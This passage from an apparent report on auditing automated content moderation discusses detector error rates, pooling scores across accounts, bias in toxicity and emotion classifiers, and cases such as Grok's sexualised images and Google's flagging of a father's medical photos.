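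The result also depends on what counts as chance. Iannucci and colleagues tried four definitions and found that the choice changed their conclusions. If two accounts share a news story within minutes of each other, that looks suspicious to someone who expects posts to be spread evenly over time, but not to someone who expects most people to share a story soon after it breaks.

### What else could produce sixty flags?

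The probability of one in a million for the thirty channels rules out little except luck. Sixty flags could still have a dull explanation:

- **A shared detector error.** Suppose a software update makes the detector mistake another 0.5% of harmless videos for nudity, perhaps because of beige leotards. That adds 30 flags among 6,000 videos. Since every channel goes through the same software, the extra flags are spread across the channels just as a real trend would be.
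- **Selection by engagement.** Suppose each channel really has 1,000 videos, five of which the detector would flag, and the analyst takes the 200 most watched. If flagged videos are twice as likely as others to be in that selection, each channel will contribute two flags on average. This is plausible, since flagged videos in the kidfluencer audit drew more views.
- **Repeated uploads.** A family might publish a bath scene in a full video, a short clip and a yearly compilation. If every scene appears three times, 60 flags represent only 20 scenes, where the analyst should have expected 10. The probability of that by luck is 0.3%, which is still low but three thousand times higher than one in a million.

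To tell these apart, an analyst has to watch the flagged videos and a random sample of the unflagged ones. The flagged videos would reveal the leotards and the copies, and the unflagged sample would show what the detector misses. The analyst also needs the total number of videos screened and a usual rate measured on videos chosen in the same way. For example, the rate for all family videos is the wrong comparison for a set of popular ones. A later section covers how to correct a total with a hand-checked sample.

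Fontana and colleagues used an AI model to search 50,041 conversations in which Grok had generated an image, and it flagged 2,643. One person then reviewed every flag and confirmed 1,526, which lowered the measured rate from 5.3% to 3%.

Their check for missed cases was much smaller. People labelled only 100 conversations that the model hadn't flagged, and judging from the published error rates, it had missed about one. If 1% of the roughly 47,000 unflagged conversations were missed cases, that would add another 470 and raise the rate from 3% to 4%. The true number could easily be much lower or higher, since this estimate is based on about one case. The study also had to leave out 1,436 conversations because their images were no longer available, and X may have removed some of those images for breaking its rules.

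Grouping the confirmed cases by account also showed that a few users were responsible for a disproportionate share, which image-by-image review would miss. The cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for 20% of them, or about 34 each. Suspending those nine individuals would have had a noticeable effect but left the other 80% of cases unaddressed.

### Single decisions or error rates?

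In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that it is misleading to treat moderation like a court system, in which a platform applies its rules to one post after another and anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal. Douek argues that when regulators rely on this picture to decide what platforms should answer for, it leads to "accountability theater".

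Part of the argument is about scale. Douek's earlier article *Governing Online Speech* (2021) describes a shift from treating each post as decisive to balancing interests across a whole system. Platforms that make millions of decisions are certain to make mistakes, so they have to choose which kinds to make and how often.

Appeals do little about that choice. Suppose a detector wrongly removes 1% of 10 million harmless posts, or 100,000. If users appeal 2% of those removals and win every time, the platform restores 2,000 posts and the other 98,000 stay down. Halving the false positive rate would keep 50,000 of those posts up, including some by people who would never have appealed.

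Case-by-case review also misses some important choices because they aren't decisions about individual posts. The families whose home videos YouTube recommended to the wrong people had nothing to appeal, because YouTube hadn't removed anything. Douek therefore wants more attention to the decisions platforms make beforehand about how to design and run their systems. A Jotwell review summarises this as learning from administrative law instead of from the courts.

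The argument about patterns is convincing, but the people harmed still need a remedy. If Grok has altered a woman's photo, reducing the rate of such images won't remove hers. Individual redress can also work when a platform prioritizes it. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of X in which reports of non-consensual sexual images led to no removals over three weeks, while copyright reports led to fast removals.

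This is a good reason to keep appeals and complaints, but they are a poor measure of how a platform is doing. When hundreds of people complain about the same feature, a regulator can learn that there is a problem but not how common it is, because many victims don't know about the images or don't have the energy to report them. A platform could also reduce complaints by making its complaint form harder to find.

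### "Systemic risk" in the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, combines both approaches. Platforms must give users reasons when they remove a post, and users can complain to the platform or take the dispute to an out-of-court body.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" that arise from the design and use of their services, including their recommendation systems, and then take reasonable steps to reduce them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. Eder (2024), in *Making systemic risk assessments work*, presents these assessments as a way to address the harm that content moderation does to society, and refers to Douek's work.

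The Act doesn't set a numerical threshold for systemic risk, but it requires platforms to consider how severe and how probable each risk is. One case can show that a harm is severe. To estimate the harm's probability, a platform has to divide the number of cases by the number of times it could have happened, so it can't meet this duty by describing a few incidents and how it dealt with them.

In early 2026, the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Act, citing risks from Grok such as manipulated sexual images. Fontana and colleagues found new cases throughout the 37 days they studied, usually in a low single-digit percentage of each day's image conversations, so the problem wasn't confined to the burst in January. It also persisted after X tightened its rules, which is stronger evidence of a systemic risk than the 3% alone, which X could call a small share.

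Outsiders often struggle to get the denominator because the platform holds it. Fontana and colleagues used ten accounts to repeatedly check the page that lists Grok's latest replies. This gave them an approximately random sample of public conversations but no access to private ones. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into AI-generated sexual images shared without consent. For the January estimate, the Times had to get the total number of images from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X.

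## When does pooling posts or accounts misjudge their content?

Counting flags across many channels can expose a shared problem that reviewers miss when they check one video at a time. Platforms and researchers also pool the scores of everything one person has posted to describe that person. This goes wrong when a detector keeps misreading the same habit of speech or the same kind of picture, because each new post adds the same error to the pooled score.

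### Drag queens and white nationalists

Perspective, a program from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, or roughly how rude, disrespectful or unreasonable it is. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) uses it to score tweets by well-known American drag queens and by white nationalists, then compares the accounts' averages. The drag queens were former contestants on *RuPaul's Drag Race*, and the white nationalists came from a HuffPost list of 62 self-described white nationalists on Twitter.

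The two groups' scores overlapped. *Algorithmic content moderation and the LGBTQ+ community's freedom of expression* (Sulmicelli, 2023) reports results for 114,000 tweets, in which the drag queens' accounts averaged between about 17% and 38% and the white nationalists' between 21% and 29%. So at least one drag queen scored well above every white nationalist, and at least one scored below them all. The ranges don't show which group scored higher overall.

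Dias Oliva and colleagues attribute the high scores to "mock impoliteness", the insults that LGBTQ people trade among themselves to cope with hostility. In Leiden University's *Why a drag queen is given less exposure than a white supremacist* (2020), the researcher Eduard Fosch Villaronga points out that drag queens may call each other "bitch" as a term of endearment. Perspective gave that word on its own a score of 98%.

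Mock insults can't be the whole explanation. Perspective also gave the single words "gay", "lesbian" and "queer" toxicity scores of 76%, 61% and 51%, so a drag queen could probably raise her average just by advertising a gay pride event. The effect may be smaller when the words appear in a sentence, as they usually do in tweets.

Averaging an account's scores hides both problems. Suppose a drag queen posts 100 tweets. The 25 in which she greets friends with an affectionate insult score 0.9 each, and the other 75 score 0.1, so her average is 0.30. A white nationalist who argues in courteous prose that immigrants should leave might score 0.25 on every tweet. Anyone who read ten tweets from each account would know which one was hostile, but the drag queen's account has the higher average.

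Perspective measures rudeness, and the drag queen in this example does use more rude words, but it is a mistake to treat rudeness as a measure of hatred. The comparison may also have made the white nationalists look less abusive than they were, since Twitter had presumably suspended some of the most abusive ones before the researchers collected any tweets.

### Do language models understand reclaimed slurs?

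These results are now mostly of historical interest because Perspective API's last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research, so many published figures still depend on it.

Platforms are turning to large language models, which can apply a written policy to a post. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether such models recognise reclaimed slurs, insults that members of the targeted group have adopted for themselves. They gave eight systems 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men, and "bitch". Four were general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other four were built for moderation. At least five members of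 the relevant community had labelled each post.

The systems agreed poorly with the annotators' majority label, with a Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30, where 0 is chance. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions.

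A third system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post, partly because of how the researchers tested it. WildGuard's developers designed it mainly to check people's requests to chatbots, and the researchers counted its verdict of "harmful request" as "derogatory".

Better instructions helped some systems, but not always by making them better at telling reclaimed language from abuse. When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language doesn't violate the policy, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. With the same threshold, the system would flag fewer harmless posts but miss more abusive ones.

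The human labels in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) are less reliable than they seem. They came from 21 people, and members of the same community often disagreed. On a scale similar to kappa, agreement was 0.21 for "bitch", 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word.

The software also did best on "bitch" and worst on the n-word. Chance and Chang conclude that the errors affect Black users most. They may be right, but some of the gap probably comes from the labels, because a program can't agree much with the majority label when the labelers are almost evenly split.

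A post on its own may also lack the information that decides its meaning. To label a post as reclaimed or derogatory, the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, while a moderator who sees only the text has to guess whether that is true. For the n-word and the f-word, Perspective's scores matched the annotators' judgments better when the annotators imagined that someone outside the group had written the post.

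Other posts from the same account could supply the missing fact. A moderator who sees from them that the author is a drag queen talking to friends can understand the insult. An account's history is well used when it helps to interpret a post in this way, but averaging the posts' scores discards the context that makes this possible.

Jokes and casual swearing cause similar errors. The false positives in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) include a flippant post about quarrelling pop fans and a request for a vulgar joke. Its false negatives include a post that disparages Somali immigrants as a group without using threatening words. These are single examples, so they don't show how common either mistake is.

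Whether a post is flagged also depends on the system. Researchers at the Annenberg School for Communication compared seven systems, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and found that some flagged hate speech that others accepted. The differences were especially large for some demographic groups. Someone who posts the same things on two platforms could therefore have a clean record on one and a bad record on the other.

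The models named here are all old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the open models that Chance and Chang tested are small. Current frontier models may well understand reclaimed slurs better, but checking this would require posts for which it is known who was speaking to whom.

### Bath time and the skin rule

Nudity detectors can misjudge photos of ordinary childcare, much as other detectors can misjudge affectionate insults. Parents undress small children to wash them, change them and check them for rashes, and many take photographs.

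One simple way to define nudity is by the percentage of a picture or body that is bare skin. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues, who considered such rules for the Dutch family vlogs, warn that a fixed percentage can make normal care look suspect. It can also miss pictures that deserve attention, as these invented examples show for a rule that flags any picture with more than 30% skin:

| Picture | Bare skin | Flagged? | Cause for concern? |
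|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up of a baby's rash, for a doctor | 70% | Yes | No |
| Toddler in a nappy, filling the frame | 45% | Yes | No |
| Child in a leotard, posed to attract sexual comments | 20% | No | Yes |
| Naked child across a bathroom, in a public vlog | 5% | No | Yes |

The percentage of skin in a picture depends heavily on how close the camera is. It doesn't show who took the picture, why, or who can see it. Moving the threshold doesn't solve this, because the two harmless pictures in these examples have the most skin. A threshold low enough to flag the picture of the child across the bathroom would also flag nearly every holiday photograph.

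Developers can instead train a classifier on labelled pictures, but the law prevents most of them from collecting pictures of child abuse, so they rely largely on pictures of adult nudity. A classifier trained on adults may miss a half-dressed toddler because the picture lacks the adult features it learned to detect. It may also flag a toddler's bare chest because it learned to count women's bare chests as nudity. Tagging scenes as "bathing" or "medical" would add some of the missing context, but Martinez Pandiani and colleagues object that it would also produce an invasive catalogue of a family's home life.

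### A father's photographs for the doctor

In August 2022, Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* reported on a father in San Francisco, whom she called Mark. In February 2021, his toddler had painful swelling in the groin. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone automatically copied the pictures to his Google account.

Two days later, Google disabled the account for "harmful content". Mark lost his email, contacts, photographs and phone number, which also came from Google. He explained the medical reason in an appeal, but the company rejected the appeal.

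Google also reported him, and the San Francisco police used a search warrant to obtain the contents of his account. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't reach him, because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Google still refused to restore the account. Hill found a father in Houston with a very similar story.

Human review didn't prevent the mistake. Google told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures. The pictures were innocent because the nurse had asked for them, but reviewers couldn't see that from the pictures alone. The police had more of the context and reached the opposite conclusion.

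Google also searched the rest of the account and found a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember it, but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning. A family that is relaxed about nakedness at home will produce many such recordings, so a second one is weak evidence of anything else. A reviewer who already suspected Mark might well have taken it as confirmation anyway.

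### Thirty matches before anyone looks

Platforms can try to protect people like Mark by waiting for several flags before they act. Apple planned to do this in a system it announced in August 2021, to find images of child abuse in photographs that people uploaded to its iCloud service. It worked in three steps:

1. The phone would turn each photograph into a short code, called a perceptual hash, which stays the same if someone resizes or compresses the picture.
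2. It would compare the code with those of known abuse images from child-safety organisations, without revealing to Apple whether a single picture had matched.
3. Once an account had about 30 matches, Apple could decrypt reduced versions of the matching pictures, and a person would check them before the company reported anyone.

Apple wanted the chance of wrongly flagging an account to be below one in a trillion. Its *Security Threat Model Review* from that month reports three false matches in a test on 100 million ordinary images. Apple cautiously assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. If errors were independent, a library of a million photographs would then produce one false match on average. A threshold of 15 would have met the target, so the threshold of 30 left a wide margin.

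Privacy researchers objected that governments could force Apple to search for other kinds of pictures. Apple postponed the system within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022.

Mark's photographs were new, so they almost certainly would not have matched anything under this design. Finding new abuse images requires a classifier, which makes many more mistakes than matching does, and a threshold of 30 gives much less protection when a classifier is used.

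Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless photographs and an account holds 10,000 of them. It will raise 10 false flags on average. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one photograph makes a mistake on another no more likely, the probability of exactly k flags is

P(k) = C(10,000, k) × 0.001^k × 0.999^(10,000 − k)

where C(10,000, k) is the number of ways to choose k photographs from 10,000. Adding up the probabilities for 30 flags or more gives about 1 in 4 million. A company might reasonably conclude that an account with 30 flags is very unlikely to be innocent.

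But one evening a parent holds down the shutter button and takes 30 nearly identical photographs of a child in the bath. If the classifier misreads one of them, it will probably misread them all. The account then reaches 30 flags through a single mistake:

| How the errors occur among 10,000 harmless photographs | False flags on average | Chance of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | 1 in 4 million |
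| One burst of 30 stands or falls together, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same burst, with a 1 in 10 chance of a mistake | 13 | 1 in 10 |
| Every photograph belongs to a burst of 30 | 10 | 28% |

The third row is probably more realistic than the second, because the rate of 1 in 1,000 is an average over all kinds of photographs, and most of a classifier's false alarms will come from bath and beach pictures rather than sunsets or parking tickets.

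Because families photograph different things, some accounts can reach the threshold through false flags alone, even without bursts. Suppose the classifier misreads 10% of bath and beach pictures and nothing else, and the average account has 100 of these among its 10,000 photographs. The overall error rate is still 1 in 1,000, but a family with 300 such pictures will get 30 false flags on average and has about a 53% chance of reaching the threshold. The accounts that reach it would mostly belong to parents who take many bath and beach pictures.

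Counting each burst as one picture would help, but next week's photographs will show the same child in the same bath. Perceptual hashes have a similar problem. They are designed to give near-duplicates the same or similar codes, so if one picture in a burst matched by accident, the others might too.

So the figure of 1 in 4 million provides no useful information about a real family's account. To replace it, a company would have to measure how often whole accounts of harmless family photographs reach 30 flags.

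### Rates across accounts and verdicts on one person

Pooled scores can still support claims about how common something is across many accounts if researchers check the detector's errors in each group. Suppose Perspective flags 30% of the drag queens' tweets and 25% of the white nationalists'. Researchers read 200 flagged tweets from each group and find that 10% of the drag queens' are hostile, compared with 80% of the white nationalists'. Tweets that are both flagged and hostile then make up about 3% of all the drag queens' tweets and 20% of all the white nationalists', which reverses the order of the flag rates. The researchers would also need to read some unflagged tweets, since the detector can easily miss courteous racism.

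Without such checks, a comparison can fail however many messages it includes. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective scored German text as more toxic than text in other languages. It compared scores for the same tweets in German and in English translation, and on average Perspective would have led moderators to act on four times as many in German. Earlier research had used Perspective to compare Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory and found the German ones more toxic than the English ones. Some or all of that difference may come from the software, and collecting more messages wouldn't have revealed the bias.

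Detection errors can also produce what looks like a social pattern. *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* (2023) used its own detector on 89.6 million tweets from 43,151 users and found that the toxicity of the accounts people engage with helps to predict their own. Pooling suits this claim because it describes a tendency across accounts. But drag queens talk to each other, and if a detector misreads their insults as toxic, both they and the accounts they engage with will appear toxic, producing the same correlation. Checking tweets from several communities by hand could show how much of the pattern is real.

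Labeling errors matter much more for judgments about single accounts than for findings about a group. *A longitudinal study of the top 1% toxic Twitter profiles* (2023) used Perspective to select the most toxic 1% of 143,000 profiles, or about 1,430. Suppose that 1,144 of these are abusive and the other 286 belong to people who insult their friends affectionately. A finding about the group, such as how often its members post, might change only a little if researchers removed the 286. But the label would be false for each of those 286 people, and a platform that suspended every profile on the list would be wrong about one in five of them.

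An error rate for the whole list doesn't show which fifth of the entries are wrong. For one person, the relevant error rate is how often the detector misreads that person's posts, which can be found only by reading them. A high score can be a reason to read an account sooner, but the decision about its owner should be based on the posts.

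## How can one test whether cases are comparable?

Researchers discovered Perspective's problems with German and with drag queens' insults by checking its scores one group at a time. Anyone can run a similar check before pooling scores. It takes five steps:

1. List the strata that could change what a signal means. For family vlogs, these might include the genre, whether the scene is staged, the child's age and skin tone, and the family's culture.
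2. Draw a random sample from each stratum and have people label it without seeing the detector's scores.
3. Compare the detector's sensitivity and false positive rate between strata.
4. Compare how far the annotators agree in each stratum.
5. Repeat the main analysis with another unit, such as channels instead of videos, and see whether the conclusion holds.

The analyst can pool the scores if the error rates are close, or correct each stratum with its own rates if they differ, as in the two-channel example. If annotators can't agree on what the label means in one stratum, no correction will help, and it is better to keep the strata apart.

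The most important stratum may not be obvious. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* tested five recognisers on photographs of children and found the largest gap in accuracy between closed mouths (69%) and open ones (46%). About two-thirds of the errors on open-mouthed faces were "surprise". Children scream and laugh with their mouths open, so a difference between pranks and breakfasts may partly reflect how often the children's mouths are open.

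Training data can also suggest which comparisons to make first. In *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025) deliberately skewed training sets and found that links between a group and a particular emotion carried over into recognisers more strongly than a general shortage of that group did. If most of the angry faces in a training set belong to men, for example, it makes sense to start by comparing men's and women's anger scores.

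### How many videos to label

If a detector wrongly flags a share f of n labelled non-cases, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n):

| Labelled non-cases per stratum | False positive rate of 5% | False positive rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±4 points | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±2 points | ±5 points |
| 1,600 | ±1 point | ±2 points |

A hundred non-cases per stratum are enough to reveal the gap between 5% and 40% in the two-channel example, but often too few to reveal a gap between 5% and 10%. An 80% chance of detecting the smaller gap requires about 430 non-cases per stratum.

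Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the strata are comparable. If the detector wrongly flags 10 of 100 non-cases in the sample from each stratum, the true false-positive rates could still differ by about 8 points. When true cases are rare, a gap that large would shift the share of videos flagged by almost as much. So the analyst should decide in advance how large a gap would change the conclusion, and label enough videos to rule it out.

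Sensitivity is harder to measure because it can be estimated only from true cases. If 5% of pranks show real distress, a random sample of 100 pranks will contain about five true cases. A detector that catches four of the five could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 28% to 99%. Finding 100 true cases would mean labelling about 2,000 pranks. Labelling extra flagged videos finds cases faster, but the analyst then has to give those videos less weight because they are overrepresented in the sample.

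It is easy to forget to weight results by how common each kind of case is. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) examined about 380 images from each of two popular training sets, AffectNet and RAF-DB, which supposedly show natural expressions. They judged 46.5% and 35.3% of the images to be posed, with margins of error of about five percentage points. But they sampled equal numbers of images for each emotion, while both datasets contain far more happy faces than any other kind, so the percentages describe the samples more accurately than they describe the full datasets.

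The margins in the table also assume the videos are independent. Suppose 100 pranks come from four channels, 25 from each, and the detector's errors within a channel have a correlation of just 0.1. The sample is then only as precise as about 29 independent videos, and the margin for a rate of 40% grows from 10 points to 18. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* dealt with such dependence by repeatedly drawing children at random, keeping all the photographs of each child together, and recalculating the gap each time. The spread of the results shows how much the gap depends on which children were in the dataset.

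### Do the annotators agree equally well?

Error rates mean little if the labels are unreliable, and agreement on labels can differ between groups of annotators. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) had people label the emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Annotators who were African American and spoke AAVE agreed with one another about anger fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.50 among the other annotators.

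Kappa can differ between strata even when annotators agree equally often, because it falls when one label is rare. If two annotators agree on 94% of videos and each marks half of them as distress, kappa is 0.88. If each marks only 5% as distress, the same agreement gives a kappa of 0.37, since two people who rarely use a label will agree most of the time by chance. An analyst who finds a lower kappa for everyday videos than for pranks should therefore check how common distress is in each before concluding that everyday videos are harder to judge.

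### What psychologists do with questionnaires

Psychologists face the same problem when they compare questionnaire scores between countries. They test for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of a feeling get the same score on average, whatever their group. When people in two groups feel the same but tend to answer a question differently, that question shows differential item functioning.

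*Measurement invariance of the center for epidemiological studies depression scale (CES-D)* describes a comparison of older people in China and the Netherlands. At the same underlying level of depression, the Chinese participants were more inclined to endorse an item about failure and another about feeling good. Endorsing the first raises a person's depression score and endorsing the second lowers it, so the two differences may partly cancel out. Total scores could then look comparable even though responses to these items are not.

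Researchers usually test for invariance in stages:

| Level | What has to be the same in each group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | The general structure |
| Metric | How strongly each question tracks the feeling | Correlations with other things |
| Scalar | The answer to expect at a given level of the feeling | Averages |

*A cross-sectional study examining the reliability and invariance* tested a depression, anxiety and stress questionnaire on students in ten countries and regions. The questionnaire passed at the first two levels but not at the scalar level, so the researchers advise against comparing averages. *Comparability and reliability of the positive and negative affect scales* found that the European Social Survey's questions about positive feelings reached the metric level in every country studied. A researcher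 could therefore compare how strongly happiness is related to income in two of those countries.

The same distinction applies to software. A detector that adds 0.2 to every fear score in pranks would fail at the scalar level, so comparing its scores for pranks and everyday videos would be misleading, but it could still rank pranks against one another. To check for such an offset, an analyst can compare the software's scores for pranks and everyday videos that people rated as equally frightening.

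Questionnaire tests identify questions whose answers follow a different pattern from the rest, so if people in one country give higher answers to every question, the shift looks like a real difference in feeling. Comparing software with human ratings avoids this problem but depends on people judging both kinds of video by the same standard.

### What one accuracy figure can hide

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, showed that averages can hide errors. It tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

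Existing test sets could easily have concealed this. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, note that darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one common test set. A program that misclassified a third of them and 1% of everyone else would still be 97.6% accurate overall. Buolamwini and Gebru instead collected official photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries, which gave them roughly balanced groups with similar lighting and poses.

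The study tested gender classification rather than emotion recognition, and follow-up work found that the companies had since reduced the gaps. The original study is better evidence of how an average can hide such gaps than of how any current program performs.

#### Anger in Black faces

A common worry about emotion recognition systems is that they will label Black people as angry when they aren't. Human observers sometimes make this mistake. Amy Halberstadt and colleagues found that prospective teachers were more likely to mistakenly see anger in Black children than in white children.

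The finding doesn't hold everywhere. In *Masking our emotions*, participants wrongly saw anger more often in White actors than in Black ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The two results don't contradict each other, because the actors here were adults making textbook expressions and the participants weren't prospective teachers. Together, though, they suggest that the bias in a training set will depend on who labelled it and what kinds of faces they saw.

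Khan and Stinson tested software for the bias by running two emotion recognisers on photographs of people from seven racial groups. Of the faces that the software labelled with a negative emotion such as anger or sadness, 23.4% of the White ones were smiling, compared with 33% of the Black ones and 37.7% of the Southeast Asian ones.

This result is suggestive, but it also depends on how often people in each group smile, so it isn't a comparison of false positive rates. Suppose that a recogniser gives a negative label to 10% of smiling faces and 60% of unsmiling ones in every group. If half of a group's photographs show smiles, 14% of its negative labels will be on smiling faces. If 70% do, the figure will be 28%, even though the software's error rates are the same. To settle the question, researchers would need to know what share of each group's smiling faces the software labelled as negative.

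*Whose Face Is It Anyway?* found almost no difference in overall accuracy between Black children (60%) and White children (61%). This is somewhat reassuring, but software can be equally accurate for two groups and still make different errors, such as mistaking one group for angry and the other for sad. Accuracy was lowest for South Asian children, at 53%, but there were only ten of them, and the researchers call this result exploratory.

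Similar error rates are also not enough if the software works poorly for everyone. On one set of videos of children's spontaneous reactions, the five models labeled 30% to 42% of clips correctly, while always answering "happy" would have been right for 34%. A good result on one collection also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. When the researchers retrained the last layer of each model on three collections of children's photographs, accuracy on a fourth barely improved on average for some models and fell for others. An analyst who wants to pool family vlogs therefore has to run the test on family vlogs.

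#### Anger in Black people's tweets

The evidence is stronger for text. Dorn and colleagues found that SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with few AAVE features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, made far fewer such errors, but its false positive rate for anger was still 2.8 times as high for AAVE. It also missed joy four times as often.

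SpanEmo's rates are so high partly because the researchers counted an emotion as present if it scored 0.05 or more, though a higher threshold might not remove the gap.

The comparison may be biased because the two kinds of tweets had different annotators. Only AAVE speakers determined the labels for tweets with many AAVE features, while all the annotators contributed to the rest. The AAVE speakers generally saw more anger than the others did, so fewer of the software's anger labels would count as false, and the gap for anger probably looks smaller than it is. The gap for disgust could look larger than it is, because the other annotators saw more disgust in AAVE than its speakers did.

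### Changing the unit

Dorn and colleagues also applied the software to 2.7 million tweets and compared neighbourhoods. SpanEmo detected more anger in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (correlation 0.27). Someone who saw only this result might conclude that these neighbourhoods were angrier.

SpanEmo's errors could produce such a pattern by themselves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of tweets are angry everywhere and that SpanEmo catches 90% of them. With the false positive rates above, it would flag about 32% of tweets with few AAVE features and 63% of those with many. It would then label 44% of tweets as angry in a neighbourhood where 40% of tweets have many AAVE features, and 33% in one where 5% do. The neighbourhoods may also differ in real anger, but the pooled scores can't show whether they do.

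Changing the unit of analysis can also reveal that videos that look similar were produced under very different conditions. Wei and colleagues describe a kidfluencer operation that presents itself as an ordinary family but has a 50-person production team and uploads daily across 13 channels. They point out that no single video is necessarily harmful, and that the amount of work is visible only when all the channels are viewed together. One of these videos may be comparable with a family's home recording for studying how often a child smiles, but not for studying how much the child works.

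### The limits of breaking results down by group

#### Too few people and too many comparisons

Each further division of the cases makes the groups smaller. Five genres, two age groups and two skin tones make 20 groups, which would require 2,000 labelled non-cases at 100 per group. The emotions of most interest may be too rare to analyse. In *Exploring the contextual factors affecting multimodal emotion recognition in videos*, Bhattacharya, Gupta and Yang (2021) studied how recognition varied with the speaker's gender and the clip's length. Only 53 of their 2,176 clips showed fear, so they left fear out of that analysis.

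Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an analyst makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction, a strict one, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Khan and Stinson compared six groups with White people, once for smiling faces and once for neutral ones, and found significant differences in ten of the 12 comparisons. By my calculation from their published statistics, seven of the ten would remain significant after the correction. The difference between Black and White smiling faces would narrowly miss the corrected threshold, but the difference for neutral faces would easily meet it.

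Another option is to search for differences in half of the labelled videos and test the most striking ones on the other half. This follows Barocas and colleagues' distinction between exploratory evaluations, which look for possible problems, and confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis chosen beforehand. They think most well-known evaluations that break results down by group are exploratory.

#### Wrong categories and hidden causes

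The categories can be wrong too. The racial labels in Khan and Stinson's photographs record what observers thought, not how the people describe themselves. Skin tone is easier to observe, but it looks different under different lighting and is a poor substitute for race. "Staged" is also hard to define. When a person wasn't smiling, Khan and Stinson looked for signs such as a recognisable actor or a plain background. Relying on these signs can miss an ordinary person who is pretending.

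Even if the categories are correct, one can't infer the cause of a gap between groups from the gap alone. For example, Barocas and colleagues describe a US government test in which face recognition software failed to match photographs of Asian people more often than those of Black or white people. According to the test's report, this might be because the time between photographs differed among the groups.

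The gap between open and closed mouths had a similar complication, because the two sets of photographs contained different mixes of emotions. With the mix balanced, the gap was between 10 and 21 points depending on the model, compared with 23 points in the raw average, so the mix explained only part of the gap.

#### Should error rates be equal?

A detector's flags can be less trustworthy in one group than in another even when its error rates are the same in both, so equal error rates may not be enough to make it fair. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% in both groups. Its flags will be correct 46% of the time in a group where 5% of videos are true cases, but 80% of the time in a group where 20% of videos are true cases. An inspector deciding whether to visit a family would care about that difference.

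A detector's sensitivity can also differ between genres even when it treats similar videos the same way. Suppose it catches 90% of severe distress and 50% of mild distress in every genre. If 80% of the distress in everyday videos is severe, but only 20% in pranks, its sensitivity will be 82% for everyday videos and 58% for pranks.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally across groups that differ. Making the rates match could then require worse predictions for one group. The paper recommends adding a weighted comparison to the usual breakdown by group. In this example, an analyst would reweight the everyday videos so that 20% of their distress was severe. Sensitivity would then be 58% for both genres, so severity would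 explain the whole gap.

But the weighted comparison can't show whether the detector could do better. Mild distress may be hard for anyone to see, or the developers may have trained the detector on too few examples of it. In both cases, the gap would disappear after reweighting, and the detector would still miss half of the mildly distressed children.

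## Which methods keep both the pattern and the single case?

Martinez Pandiani and colleagues advise researchers to state the assumptions that make their units comparable, audit those assumptions, use "partial aggregation strategies", and make sure they can split the results again.

An assumption is easiest to audit when it is specific enough to be wrong. One example is "A child whose face is scored as frightened is equally likely to be frightened during a prank and at breakfast." Few people would accept this once it was written down, and the test in the previous section can check it. The paper calls for "positionality-aware" audits, in which researchers also consider how their own background affects the differences they notice. A researcher without children, for instance, may not know how often toddlers scream for fun.

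A team can split results later only if it stores each score with its video, channel and type of content. Storing these details creates a privacy risk, which the next section covers.

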